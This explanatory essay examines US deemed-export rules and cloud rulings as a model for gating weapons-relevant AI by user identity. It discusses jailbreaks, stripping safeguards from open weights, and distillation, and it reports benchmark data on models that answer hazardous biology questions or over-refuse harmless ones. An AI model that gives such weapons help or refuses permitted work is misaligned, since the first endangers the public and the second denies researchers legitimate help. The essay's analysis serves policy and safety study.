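# Deemed-export licensing as a precedent for gating weapons-relevant AI by who the user is

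## What a deemed export is and why it is compared with AI access

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which US law treats as an export to that person's country. For example, suppose a manufacturer lends a professor at a US university a confidential manual on how to build a cross-flow filter, a device that separates microorganisms from liquid. The government controls these filters because they can be used in weapons work as well as medicine. If the professor shows the manual to a doctoral student who is in the country on a student visa, the law treats it as sent to her home country. Showing it to her requires a government licence if sending it there would.

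The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces this rule. Small changes to the facts in the example would alter the result. According to BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, a licence would usually not be needed to give the student an ordinary operating manual, train her to run the filter, or let her work with a listed pathogen. The rule usually applies to know-how for developing or producing the item. Research results that a laboratory intends to publish are also exempt, under the fundamental research exclusion. The manual in the example is still covered by the rule because the owner forbade publication.

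### The rule and its military counterpart

The deemed-export rule is in section 734.13 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern US exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civil and military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR that contains this section, defines an export to include "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The release is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

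Several of these words have narrow meanings. Technology is information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. A release is an act that reveals it, such as letting someone inspect a machine closely enough to learn how it works, or explaining a process aloud or in writing. Source code is software as programmers write it. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version that a computer runs. An individual is a foreign person if they are not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. A student with a green card could therefore read the manual without a licence, whatever her nationality.

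Many deemed exports need no licence. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), an employer or university needs a licence to share technology with a foreign person only if sending it to that person's country would need one. A lab can therefore need a licence to show a Chinese researcher a document that it could show a Canadian colleague without one.

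Military items come under a stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. *Export Controls* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes both systems. The ITAR cover tanks, fighter aircraft, missiles and other items on the US Munitions List, and the information they control is called "technical data". This category is wider than the EAR's "technology" in at least one way, because it can include information required merely to operate a weapon, while the EAR's category does not include instructions for operating a civilian fermenter. The ITAR also treat a release as an export to every country whose citizenship the person holds or has ever held.

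An item controlled exclusively by the State Department's list is not subject to the EAR, so an exporter first has to work out which rules apply. The Energy Department has its own regulations for technology related to producing special nuclear materials, such as plutonium. A company whose product might give advice on making plutonium, building a guided missile and growing a listed pathogen could therefore have to deal with three different departments.

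### Origin and purpose

The deemed-export rule has its legal basis in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, in which Congress authorized the executive branch to regulate exports and aimed to minimize interference with commerce. For years the rule was only an official interpretation of the regulations, until BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, wrote it into them in March 1994. In its notice, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994), the bureau said the change codified a "long standing interpretation" and brought the EAR into line with the ITAR. It did not ask for public comment first, reasoning that the rule concerned foreign and military affairs and imposed no new control. The 1979 Act lapsed in August 2001, and presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers. The EAR have again rested on an export-control statute since the Export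 Control Reform Act of 2018.

Officials wanted to stop know-how from leaving the country in people's heads. BIS's *"Deemed Export" FAQs* justify the rule on the grounds that there is no more effective way to disclose sensitive design knowledge than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. Customs inspection can't stop an engineer from flying home with a memorized process, so the control has to apply earlier, when the knowledge is disclosed.

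Whether a person's country is a good guide to the danger depends on who the adversary is. In 2006 the Commerce Secretary set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a panel of industrialists, university leaders and former officials, to review the rule. Its report, *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), described the older threat as a bloc of identifiable, largely self-isolated states. Citizenship was a useful guide then, because a visiting scientist from the bloc would probably go back to work for one of its governments. By 2007, the committee thought, the threat also included small groups with no territory, and citizenship is a much poorer guide to the danger their members pose.

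Foreign states still collect information from the US, though. US universities hosted more than two million foreign students and scholars in 2019, and GAO reported that US agencies saw a risk of some of them obtaining information that would benefit China, Russia or Iran. People who fear the misuse of AI worry about both states and terrorists, but the deemed-export rule is better suited to countering collection by states than to countering a terrorist cell.

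The committee also found that the United States was the only member of the multilateral export-control regimes that licensed deemed exports. Its allies relied largely on visa checks or did not regulate such intangible transfers at all, so there is little foreign experience to compare with the American precedent.

### Access to an AI model

An AI model like those behind Claude or ChatGPT consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn a question into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell hosted access. With hosted access, the user sends a question over the internet, the provider runs the model on its computers, and the user receives only the output (the text or code the model produces).

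A provider of hosted access can require an account, find out who is behind it, keep records and cut the user off. It can also keep safeguards in place. These are training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and filters, usually separate programs, that check the question or the answer and can block it or reroute the request. Someone who runs the model on a private machine can leave out the filters and, with some skill, train away the refusals. An identity check is therefore practical for hosted access, or when a developer hands over a copy of the weights, but not for a model that anyone can already download.

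Safeguards work less well when honest and dishonest users want the same thing, a problem that predates AI. The committee pointed out in 2007 that laboratory equipment used to produce toxins for disease research could also produce toxins for terrorists. A general-purpose AI model extends the problem to a whole field of knowledge. A vaccine researcher may need to understand how a virus enters cells, how to grow it and how it might escape the immune system, and the same answers would be useful to someone trying to make a weapon. If both type the same request, a filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish them, and either user can add a reassuring story. Facts about the user are a different kind of evidence, which deemed-export licensing has relied on for decades.

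Some writers argue that AI access can itself involve a deemed export, rather than merely resemble one. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that the outputs of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) can be controlled technology or technical data, depending on the particular exchange. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a test draws out controlled information and the tester is a foreign person, the model's answer could be a deemed export. This is the article's legal analysis, not a BIS ruling. The US government took a blunter approach in June 2026, when it briefly barred foreign nationals from two Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

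The student's manual is hard to compare with a model because the manual exists before anyone reads it, so an export officer can check it against the control list, mark it and lock it in a cabinet. A model produces an answer only when somebody asks, and its next answer to the same question may be different. Just Security therefore recommends that AI companies log the questions their own staff ask and the answers they receive, whereas other industries log who opened which stored file. Such logs make it possible to find a bad release afterwards but do not by themselves prevent one.

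### Refusing everyone or answering some

A developer whose model could give dangerous help must decide how to handle requests that are probably innocent. It can refuse everyone. It then does not need to know who its users are, nobody gains anything by faking a university post, and it treats users of every nationality the same. But legitimate researchers lose the model's help in the areas where defensive work on disease or computer security most needs it, and some will switch to models with weaker safeguards. Some dangerous requests will also still be answered, because users keep finding wordings that get past the training and the filters.

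The alternative is an identity-based tier, in which access depends on who the user is as well as on the request. People who have passed a check get an answer where members of the public get a refusal. AI developers run such tiers as trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a model with some safeguards relaxed. The check may depend on citizenship, as the deemed-export rule does, or on affiliation, meaning ties to an employer, funder, government or parent company.

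Whether an access tier for vetted users is better than refusing everyone depends on how much honest users gain and how much harm to expect from dishonest users who pass the check. That harm is roughly the number who pass multiplied by the damage each could do with the answer. If the worst outcome is a break-in at one company, a check that misses a fair number of dishonest users may still be worth having. If a single success could start an epidemic, a check that errs once in ten thousand users may be too weak, and the argument for refusing everyone becomes much stronger. A developer could therefore sensibly refuse everyone on one subject and open a tier on another. Some risk also remains after vetting, because an honest user can repeat an answer to a colleague or have their account stolen.

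Export officials have long used options between outright denial and free access. The committee illustrated the risks of each option with a hypothetical researcher from a country of concern, who has a doctorate from an American university and is the best candidate to lead a company's new project. The Defense Department has noticed that the product may have military uses. If the researcher cannot have the job, the company and the military both lose. If the researcher gets it without limits, nothing prevents them from returning home and talking to a foreign manufacturer. The government can grant a licence with conditions that put some of the information off limits, but then the project suffers.

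A model provider can make the same compromise by answering a vetted user's general questions but withholding the most detailed steps. This has the same drawback, because the withheld steps may be the ones the user needed.

### Questions for any identity gate

Anyone who restricts AI access by who the user is, whether through regulation or a company's terms of service, has to decide what to restrict and what counts as a transfer. Export officials start from a list of items and ask what information is necessary to make them. A developer has to define a capability, such as planning experiments with a dangerous pathogen, which can't be done by listing documents. It is fairly clear when someone reads a manual, but with a model, the transfer might be handing over weights, opening an account or delivering one particular answer. That choice greatly affects how often permission is needed.

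Deemed-export licensing and hosted AI access differ in how much is known about the recipient. A university that applies for a licence knows its student's name and has seen her passport. A provider of hosted access may know only an email address and a payment card, and it may not know how many people use a corporate account. The two also differ in who decides whether to grant access. Under the EAR, the university or employer applies and the government decides, while trusted-access programmes generally leave the decision to the company selling the access, which has a commercial interest in approving the customer.

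Any answer to these questions does some harm, much of it to people who were never a danger, such as a researcher who waits months for permission or takes a job abroad instead. The committee described a dilemma for the country as a whole, in which rules that are too loose let hostile foreigners acquire American knowledge and rules that are too tight cut the United States off from other countries' knowledge. A gate can do all of this harm and still fail if the people it should stop have the right citizenship and employer, or can get the same help somewhere else.

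## Deciding which information or capability is controlled

An exporter who wants to know whether a document needs a licence starts with the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive dual-use items. Its ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, cover subjects such as electronics, computers, or chemicals and micro-organisms. BIS divides each category into five groups: equipment and components, production and test gear, materials, software, and technology. Each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number. The cross-flow filter in the earlier example is in entry 2B352. The 2 stands for materials processing, the B stands for production and test gear, and the 3 usually means that BIS lists the item because of chemical or biological weapons. E stands for technology, so the know-how for making the filter is in an entry that begins with 2E.

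BIS attaches one or more reasons for control to each entry, such as national security, nuclear proliferation, missile technology, chemical and biological weapons, regional stability or anti-terrorism. The exporter looks up each reason in a chart of countries, and a mark beside the destination means the export needs a licence unless an exception applies. For a deemed export, the destination is the foreign person's country. Technology that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is classed as EAR99 and rarely needs a licence.

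Most of the entries on biological and chemical weapons cover physical things, including certain pathogens, toxins and precursor chemicals, as well as equipment such as fermenters and some chemical reactors. BIS largely follows the lists of the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate their export controls against these weapons. Separate entries cover the know-how for developing or producing a listed item and, in some cases, for using it. No entry covers knowledge simply because it would help someone build a biological weapon.

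The technology entries generally cover only know-how that is "required" for the listed item, which the EAR define as the portion peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance or function. A company's method for building a fermenter that meets the listed specification would be covered, but its general notes on keeping equipment sterile probably would not. Exporters usually make this judgement themselves and can ask BIS for a formal classification if they are unsure.

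### Rules for unlisted items

Weapons programmes also buy ordinary goods that no list would include. Since the early 1990s the EAR have therefore had "catch-all" rules, which depend on what the recipient will do with an item. Sections 744.2, 744.3 and 744.4 require a licence to export any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knows that it will be used for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how these rules could apply to AI.

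Knowledge here includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out also counts as knowing. BIS also expects exporters to resolve "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's business, before they ship. If BIS has suspicions that the exporter doesn't, it can tell the exporter that a particular transaction needs a licence.

Section 744.6 goes further and bars US persons from supporting the development, production or use of these weapons, even if everything they use is foreign-made or freely available. CSET notes that it would cover an American who used an AI model to help develop a biological weapon, whichever country the model came from.

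An AI developer could borrow this approach and refuse help to anyone it knows to be working on a weapon, without first defining a dangerous capability. The rule would work well against someone who announced a plan to poison a reservoir, but a provider of hosted access usually knows almost nothing about a user's purpose, so it would do little about someone who gave an innocent reason for asking. CSET also points out that export controls do not cover activity wholly inside the United States that involves no foreign person. Criminal law covers an American planning an attack at home, but a gate copied from the EAR would not, even though such a person is among those a developer most needs to stop.

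### Why published science is exempt

The exclusion for published information removes most scientific knowledge from export control. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it further. This includes technology available through journals, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. A separate exclusion covers fundamental research.

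Control depends on whether the information is publicly available, however dangerous it may be. Sharing the confidential filter manual requires a licence, but if the manufacturer put the same text on its website, people of any nationality could read it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the usual justification, that controls on widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate research and public debate.

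This greatly limits what an AI developer can take from the list. Much of the biology that worries weapons experts is published in journals that a foreign student can read without a licence. Someone might still need help to find the relevant papers, work out which methods are reliable and fix a failed experiment. A good AI model can give that help, and the Commerce Control List has no entry for it. The list is a reasonable guide to which pathogens and machines governments consider dangerous, but a developer would still have to decide which kinds of help with them to restrict.

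### Controlling the weights

Model weights are the easiest part of an AI system to fit into the list, because they are a file. BIS tried to add them in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. One of its reasons, according to the preamble reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting advice they needed to make a weapon cheaply.

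The rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced models. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so the deemed-export rule would apply to the weights. According to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the main test was whether the developer had used 10<sup>26</sup> or more mathematical operations to train the model, counting the initial training and any later rounds. Published weights were exempt, in keeping with the general exclusion.

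The threshold could also rise as better models were published. The entry did not cover a closed model if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model on widely used benchmarks. Suppose matching the best published model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> could then have exported its weights freely, even though the model was over the original threshold. A developer could work out for itself whether the entry covered its model, or ask BIS to confirm.

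The entry therefore depended on how much computing had gone into a model and how far ahead of published models it was, neither of which measures danger. A small model trained on biological sequences might have stayed well below the threshold, while a very large model would have been covered even if its developer had removed all the hazardous biology from its training data. If a published model became good enough to help a weapon-maker, closed models of the same general ability would also have dropped out of the entry. BIS may well have thought it pointless to control them by then, but for anyone trying to restrict a particular capability, the controls would have ended just when more people had access to it.

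BIS treated foreign staff leniently. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, shows that covered weights needed a licence for every destination on regional stability grounds. But this requirement did not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 other places, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a Californian AI company could have worked with its weights without a licence under this entry. A Chinese company employing the same person in the same city would have needed a licence, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. A short-term visitor to the Californian company would probably not have qualified for the exemption.

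When BIS wrote its only list entry for AI models, it mostly ignored the citizenship of the people working on them and looked at where their employer was based. It also treated a model's answers differently from its weights. Under the rule, approved overseas data centres could offer access to AI models over the internet, and this would change only if the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

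Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the rule was never enforced. The administration formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists entry 4E091 among the parts removed on 19 November. The replacement mainly covers chips, and data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

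The list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights, and there is no record of how one would have worked. An entry might have been workable for a company deciding whether to send a model abroad, since the company would have had to classify the file only once, but it would not have helped a company decide which of its customers' questions to answer.

### Controlling the answers

Export law may already cover some of an AI model's answers, because the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by its content and by what it is needed for. A Just Security article argues that it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model produced the information. The article calls for guidance from BIS and the State Department, which had not issued any on model outputs when the article was published.

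The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, tested whether this could happen by questioning publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of the US Munitions List. An expert who had previously helped the State Department decide which items fall under the ITAR helped the researchers assess whether the answers would probably count as technical data. Every model produced information likely to count in at least one category. The researchers asked plainly, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

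This is good evidence that ordinary questions can produce answers an export lawyer would worry about, but weaker evidence that those answers are dangerous, because the researchers did not build anything from them and could not tell whether the designs would have worked. They described the test as a proof of concept. They withheld the categories they had tested to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the rules, which makes it hard for others to judge how serious the results were. The test covered military items under the ITAR and did not measure how often a model would produce controlled information about a pathogen under the EAR.

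A model's answer may not count as published information even if the model learned from the internet, and Just Security gives several reasons why. A model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, and produce something that was not in any of its sources. The EAR and the ITAR also define public information differently. A freely accessible web page is published under the EAR, but the ITAR exempt information that has reached the public through particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and certain university research, and a web page may not qualify. Finally, each answer goes to one user, so making a model available to the public does not publish everything it might write.

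The last of these points has limited force, because information that a model repeats from a journal remains published even if only one person reads the answer. The argument works best for new material, but it is harder to say how much a model has to add before the result is new. If a model puts five published steps in the right order, a lawyer could reasonably say that every step is public, and a biosecurity specialist could reply that the order was the part the user could not have worked out alone. No ruling by BIS or the State Department settles the matter for AI, so a developer that relied on the published exclusion would be taking a legal risk.

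The risk is considerable because civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning the government does not have to prove intent. Just Security suggests that the developer of a hosted model would probably count as the exporter and would not automatically be excused if a user tricked it.

### Controlling topics

Developers could instead decide in advance which subjects a model should refuse to discuss, and with whom. The most detailed public attempt at such a scheme for biology comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 questions by 15 specialists with doctorates, who accepted each question only after three rounds of review and a consensus. The paper divides the questions into three tiers.

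| Tier | Questions | Subject matter | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
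| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions that are close to a dangerous subject | Everyone |

The middle tier depends on who the user is, and this precedent might support a tier of that kind. It is also directly linked to export control, because Marshall and colleagues used the Australia Group's lists and the US government's list of "select agents" to tag questions that involve especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. A developer could use the tag to withhold answers about those agents even from verified researchers. The developer can then take the names of the organisms from the control list and use the tiers to decide which kinds of help to restrict.

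SecureBio uses the questions to measure how models treat members of the public. It scores each model on the share of the 398 hazardous questions, those in the upper two tiers, that the model refuses, and on the share of the 144 harmless Related Biology questions that it answers. A perfect model would score 100% on both. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, asking each question ten times. Refusals of the hazardous questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

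SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) has more recent figures. In early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the 398 hazardous questions but answered only 56.7% of the 144 harmless ones, refusing roughly 62. Grok 4.7 answered nearly all the harmless questions but refused only about 80% of the hazardous ones, letting through about 80. Both developers had presumably considered which questions their models should refuse, but the models' refusal rates differed widely.

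Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that even the specialists' line is partly a matter of judgement. They found that the strictest Claude models mostly went wrong on harmless questions close to the boundary, and rarely on ordinary biology. Most of the models always answered questions on one Catastrophe Avoidance theme, which the paper does not name. That theme accounted for more than 40% of the mistakes made by each of the four models that refused most reliably. Every model refused at least seven times out of ten on only 10 of the 398 hazardous questions. Exporters can disagree about how to read the Commerce Control List, but they all use the same one. AI developers have no shared list, and a user refused by one company can try another.

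A verified tier at one company gives little protection if a similarly capable model elsewhere will answer unverified users, and some users could easily switch to such a model. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions at least some of the time. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models over open-weight ones at only about four months, and no open-weight model in the original test refused even half the hazardous questions.

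The scores warrant some caution because the graders did not check whether answers were correct or would help anyone in a laboratory. A model that gives the substance of an answer with a warning gets no credit for refusing. SecureBio tested single questions in English and did not try jailbreaks or long conversations. AI companies also helped fund the development of the questions, though Marshall and colleagues report that funders had no say in the content or analysis.

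The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model answers middle-tier questions for verified users while refusing them for everyone else. SecureBio poses those 149 questions as a member of the public, so a model scores well for refusing them. It could get full marks and still refuse a verified virologist, or give the virologist answers from the most dangerous tier as well. To test this access control, SecureBio would have to ask the same questions from verified and unverified accounts and compare the results. Marshall and colleagues list further obstacles to running such a tier, including shared credentials, false identities and the difficulty of checking a person's intentions.

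### Expert hours and machine seconds

Just Security estimates that an export-control expert usually needs hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled, because the expert has to compare technical details with the wording of the regulations. A model writes its answer in seconds. If a provider received a million biology questions a day and each answer needed three hours of expert time, it would need 375,000 experts working eight-hour days, and its users would have to wait hours for each answer.

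The expert would also need facts about the recipient. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Users of a hosted model can lie about their nationality and location. If the model has combined published facts, someone also has to check whether the result had appeared anywhere before.

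According to an article in Just Security, developers cannot reliably classify answers as the model writes them, and banning every controlled subject would make the model useless for much of engineering and science. If they do neither, they risk breaking the law. The article recommends that regulators concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and accept that some controlled information in other areas will get through.

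A developer can avoid part of the problem by using experts before requests arrive. SecureBio's specialists agreed on topics and example questions, and a developer could train a filter on this kind of work to check each request almost instantly. But the filter will make more mistakes than a specialist reading one document, and it may miss a user who splits a dangerous project into many questions that each look acceptable. A filter strict enough to catch most hazardous requests can also block many harmless ones, as Opus 5.5's scores suggest.

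A filter is also much easier to change than an export regulation. BIS publishes changes to its list in the Federal Register, usually with an explanation, and companies can see exactly which entry has changed. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, the share of harmless biology questions that Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%. SecureBio traced the change to blocks applied outside the model. In a document on 9 November, Anthropic mentioned a general effort to reduce false alarms, but a biologist using the model that week could have found out where the boundary was only by asking the same question again.

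## Deciding what counts as a release

The deemed-export rule applies only when someone releases controlled information to a foreign person, so no one needs a licence under it just to keep a confidential manual that is on the control list. Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item closely enough to learn controlled technology or source code from it, or when someone passes the information on in speech or writing. BIS adopted this wording in its 2016 rule *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*.

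Inspection is usually by sight but can also be by ear or touch. A visitor who walks past a controlled fermenter probably learns nothing that would help build one. If an engineer opens the fermenter and lets the visitor study how its seals work, that may be a release even if neither of them speaks. BIS explained that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and that some of what a visitor can see isn't controlled technology.

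The older rule also listed practice, which meant applying abroad what one had learned in the United States, as a way to release technology. BIS proposed to clarify this provision, then removed it as unnecessary. An American who sets up a controlled process at a foreign plant can still release the technology, because the local staff learn it by watching and listening.

### Access without disclosure

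BIS also holds that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it reveals nothing. If the student in the earlier example has a key to the cabinet but never opens it, nobody has exported the manual.

The 2016 rule applies the same idea to databases. The person who uses a password to get technology out of a database causes the release, not the person who stored it there. In BIS's example, a hacker who steals technology without the database owner's knowledge is responsible for the theft. The owner would be liable for conspiring with the hacker, or for storing the technology there knowing that someone would take it without a required licence. Someone who hands over a password, knowing that this will lead to a release, needs the same permission as for handing over the technology. A foreign administrator who can copy an encrypted file but lacks the key has not received the technology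 if the encryption meets BIS's standard.

An AI developer who followed this approach closely would check a user's permission when the model was about to give a sensitive answer. Checking when the user opens an account is simpler, but it shuts out many people who would never have asked for anything controlled.

### Source code and object code

The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the version that a computer runs. Someone with the source code can learn how a program works and change it, but will struggle to work out its design from the object code alone. A company in Texas could let an Indian employee run a controlled program without a deemed-export licence, but might need one to show her the source code. Emailing the object code to India would still be an export, because the exclusion only covers releases inside the United States.

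Model weights have features of both source code and object code. Nobody can read the numbers and see how the model reaches an answer, so they resemble object code. But an engineer who has them can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, which is closer to what source code allows. BIS avoided the choice in the AI Diffusion Rule by listing certain weights as technology, but that entry no longer exists. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, about the two Claude models in the June 2026 order, concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

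### Software in the cloud

BIS has issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing. The first, BIS (2009), concerned businesses that rent out computing power. BIS concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider also did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

A provider that sent customers controlled software, or gave them unpublished instructions or consulting to help them use the service, could still be exporting those things. Section 744.6 also still applied, so an American provider could not knowingly help someone make a biological weapon, even through a service.

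The second opinion, in 2011, dealt with the provider's own foreign staff. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) quotes BIS's conclusion that a foreign network administrator could monitor customers' controlled technology without the provider making a deemed export, because the provider was not an "exporter". The blog objects that someone can make a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the law has to "deem" the disclosure an export. The objection is strong because the rule exists to cover disclosures where nothing leaves the country. BIS's conclusion also covers only "user-generated technology", so it gives an AI company little help with foreign staff who handle the company's own weights.

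In the third, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS considered customers who used software on an American server without downloading it. It concluded that no software was exported, even if the customer was a foreign government and the program contained controlled encryption. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* points out that someone using Photoshop this way gets the same use from it as someone who has installed it. BIS's distinction makes more sense if the aim is to stop people from learning how the software works or keeping a copy than if the danger comes from using it, as it often does with AI.

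BIS still listed all three opinions on its website in August 2026, but they are a weaker guide to AI than to ordinary cloud software. The cloud provider in the 2009 opinion could not see what its customers were running, while an AI developer's own model processes the question and generates the answer. BIS warned in that opinion that different facts could lead to different obligations. The opinions also do not bind the State Department, which controls military technical data under the ITAR. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) reported that BIS was then the only main export agency to have issued formal guidance on the subject.

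### Employees and customers

The easiest case is an employee opening or copying a model's weights. If the weights count as technology and the employee is a foreign person, the company has probably released them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control. He notes that controlling them would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. It would affect the developer's foreign staff, possibly including researchers needed to fix the safety problem that worried the government. Because BIS removed the entry for weights, a release to staff would probably need a licence only in unusual cases, such as when BIS has imposed the requirement directly on the company.

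The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a customer's prompt does not release the model, because the customer never sees its weights, source code or design. Someone could ask a model a thousand questions about virology without learning how to build it. The essay relies on BIS's position that potential access reveals nothing, and on its treatment of cloud computing as a service.

Commerce could reply that the deemed-export definition covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology. BIS kept "otherwise transferring" in 2016 because it regards releases as one kind of transfer. But the customer would still have to receive technology or source code, and has received only an answer.

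Commerce could also point to the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, which cover some cloud-based services. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work, because those sanctions rest on a different statute, which gives the president power over a wider range of dealings with foreigners than export law does. BIS stated in 2016 that the EAR do not control services as such, except under two provisions, on weapons-related help and on servicing items involved in a violation.

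*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, presents the June order as a break with this history, noting that Commerce treated remote access to a model as a release although companies had long relied on the three opinions. The older guidance favours the view that selling access to foreigners is outside the EAR, but developers can't be sure, because no court appears to have decided whether Commerce was right.

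### Answers that contain controlled technology

Rozenshtein, like Just Security, suggests that individual answers could be exports instead, because an answer can be controlled technology. If a foreign customer asks how to build a controlled cross-flow filter and the model gives the manufacturer's confidential method, the customer has learned something about the filter, even if they have learned nothing about how the model works. A release is then easy to show, but whether the information is controlled is harder to determine.

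BIS's cloud opinions do not rule out this theory. In 2014 BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology" when a customer uses cloud software, even though the software itself was not exported. In 2009 it said that instructions and consulting could be technology. A model's explanation of how to fix a failed production run is closer to consulting than to computer rental.

The user's location also matters. An answer sent from a US server to Berlin could be an ordinary export to Germany, probably even if the reader were an American on holiday. A gate that checked only citizenship would therefore miss some exports.

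The theory works less well as a reason to ban all access to a model. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the June order named the models but did not say which controlled items their answers could help someone make. Most future answers would contain nothing controlled, and BIS itself holds that potential access is not a release. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by showing that the developer's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers. If the safeguards worked well, the government would have a much weaker case for excluding customers who wanted help with ordinary work such as spreadsheets.

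### Copying a model by asking it questions

In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. The copier never obtains the original weights but can build a model with many of the same abilities. Anthropic has accused foreign AI companies, including DeepSeek, of using this method on its models. Commerce might therefore argue that access amounts to a release because a determined customer can extract what makes the model valuable.

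The Harvard Law Review essay argues, by analogy to object code, that the possibility of distilling a model should not make every prompt a release. BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code, slowly and imperfectly.

This is a good argument about the law's current wording, but it doesn't settle how dangerous distillation is. The copier doesn't need to understand the original model, and the copy may have none of its safeguards. A large set of answers might also count as information necessary to develop the new model, though most of it would probably still not be controlled, because the list has no entry for models of this kind. A developer trying to stop distillation may learn more from how an account behaves than from who opened it, since an account that sends 200,000 similar questions in a week is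 suspicious whatever its owner's nationality.

### Who the exporter would be

The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority to determine and control the sending of an item abroad. The definition ties that authority to a "principal party in interest", meaning someone who gets the main benefit of the transaction. In 2009 BIS reasoned that a foreign cloud customer who exported its own data got the main benefit, so the provider was not the exporter. But the customer could not be the exporter either, because it was outside the United States. Leaving both outside the definition may be harmless when customers retrieve their own files, but it would be a large gap if the same reasoning applied to weapons-related information that a model had written.

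A developer would find it hard to rely on that reasoning, because its model composes the answer, its servers send it, and the developer is paid. This supports Just Security's view that the developer of a hosted model would probably be the exporter. But if the customer is an American company that shows the answer to a foreign employee, the developer has sent the information to an American company, and that company has released it to the employee. BIS accepted a similar principle in 2016, when it explained that one person's export is not the cause of someone else's later re-export.

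A developer whose model is jailbroken might compare itself to the owner of a hacked database. The comparison is fairly good if a thief broke into a verified customer's account, but weaker if a user simply typed a clever question, because the developer's own system then wrote and delivered the answer.

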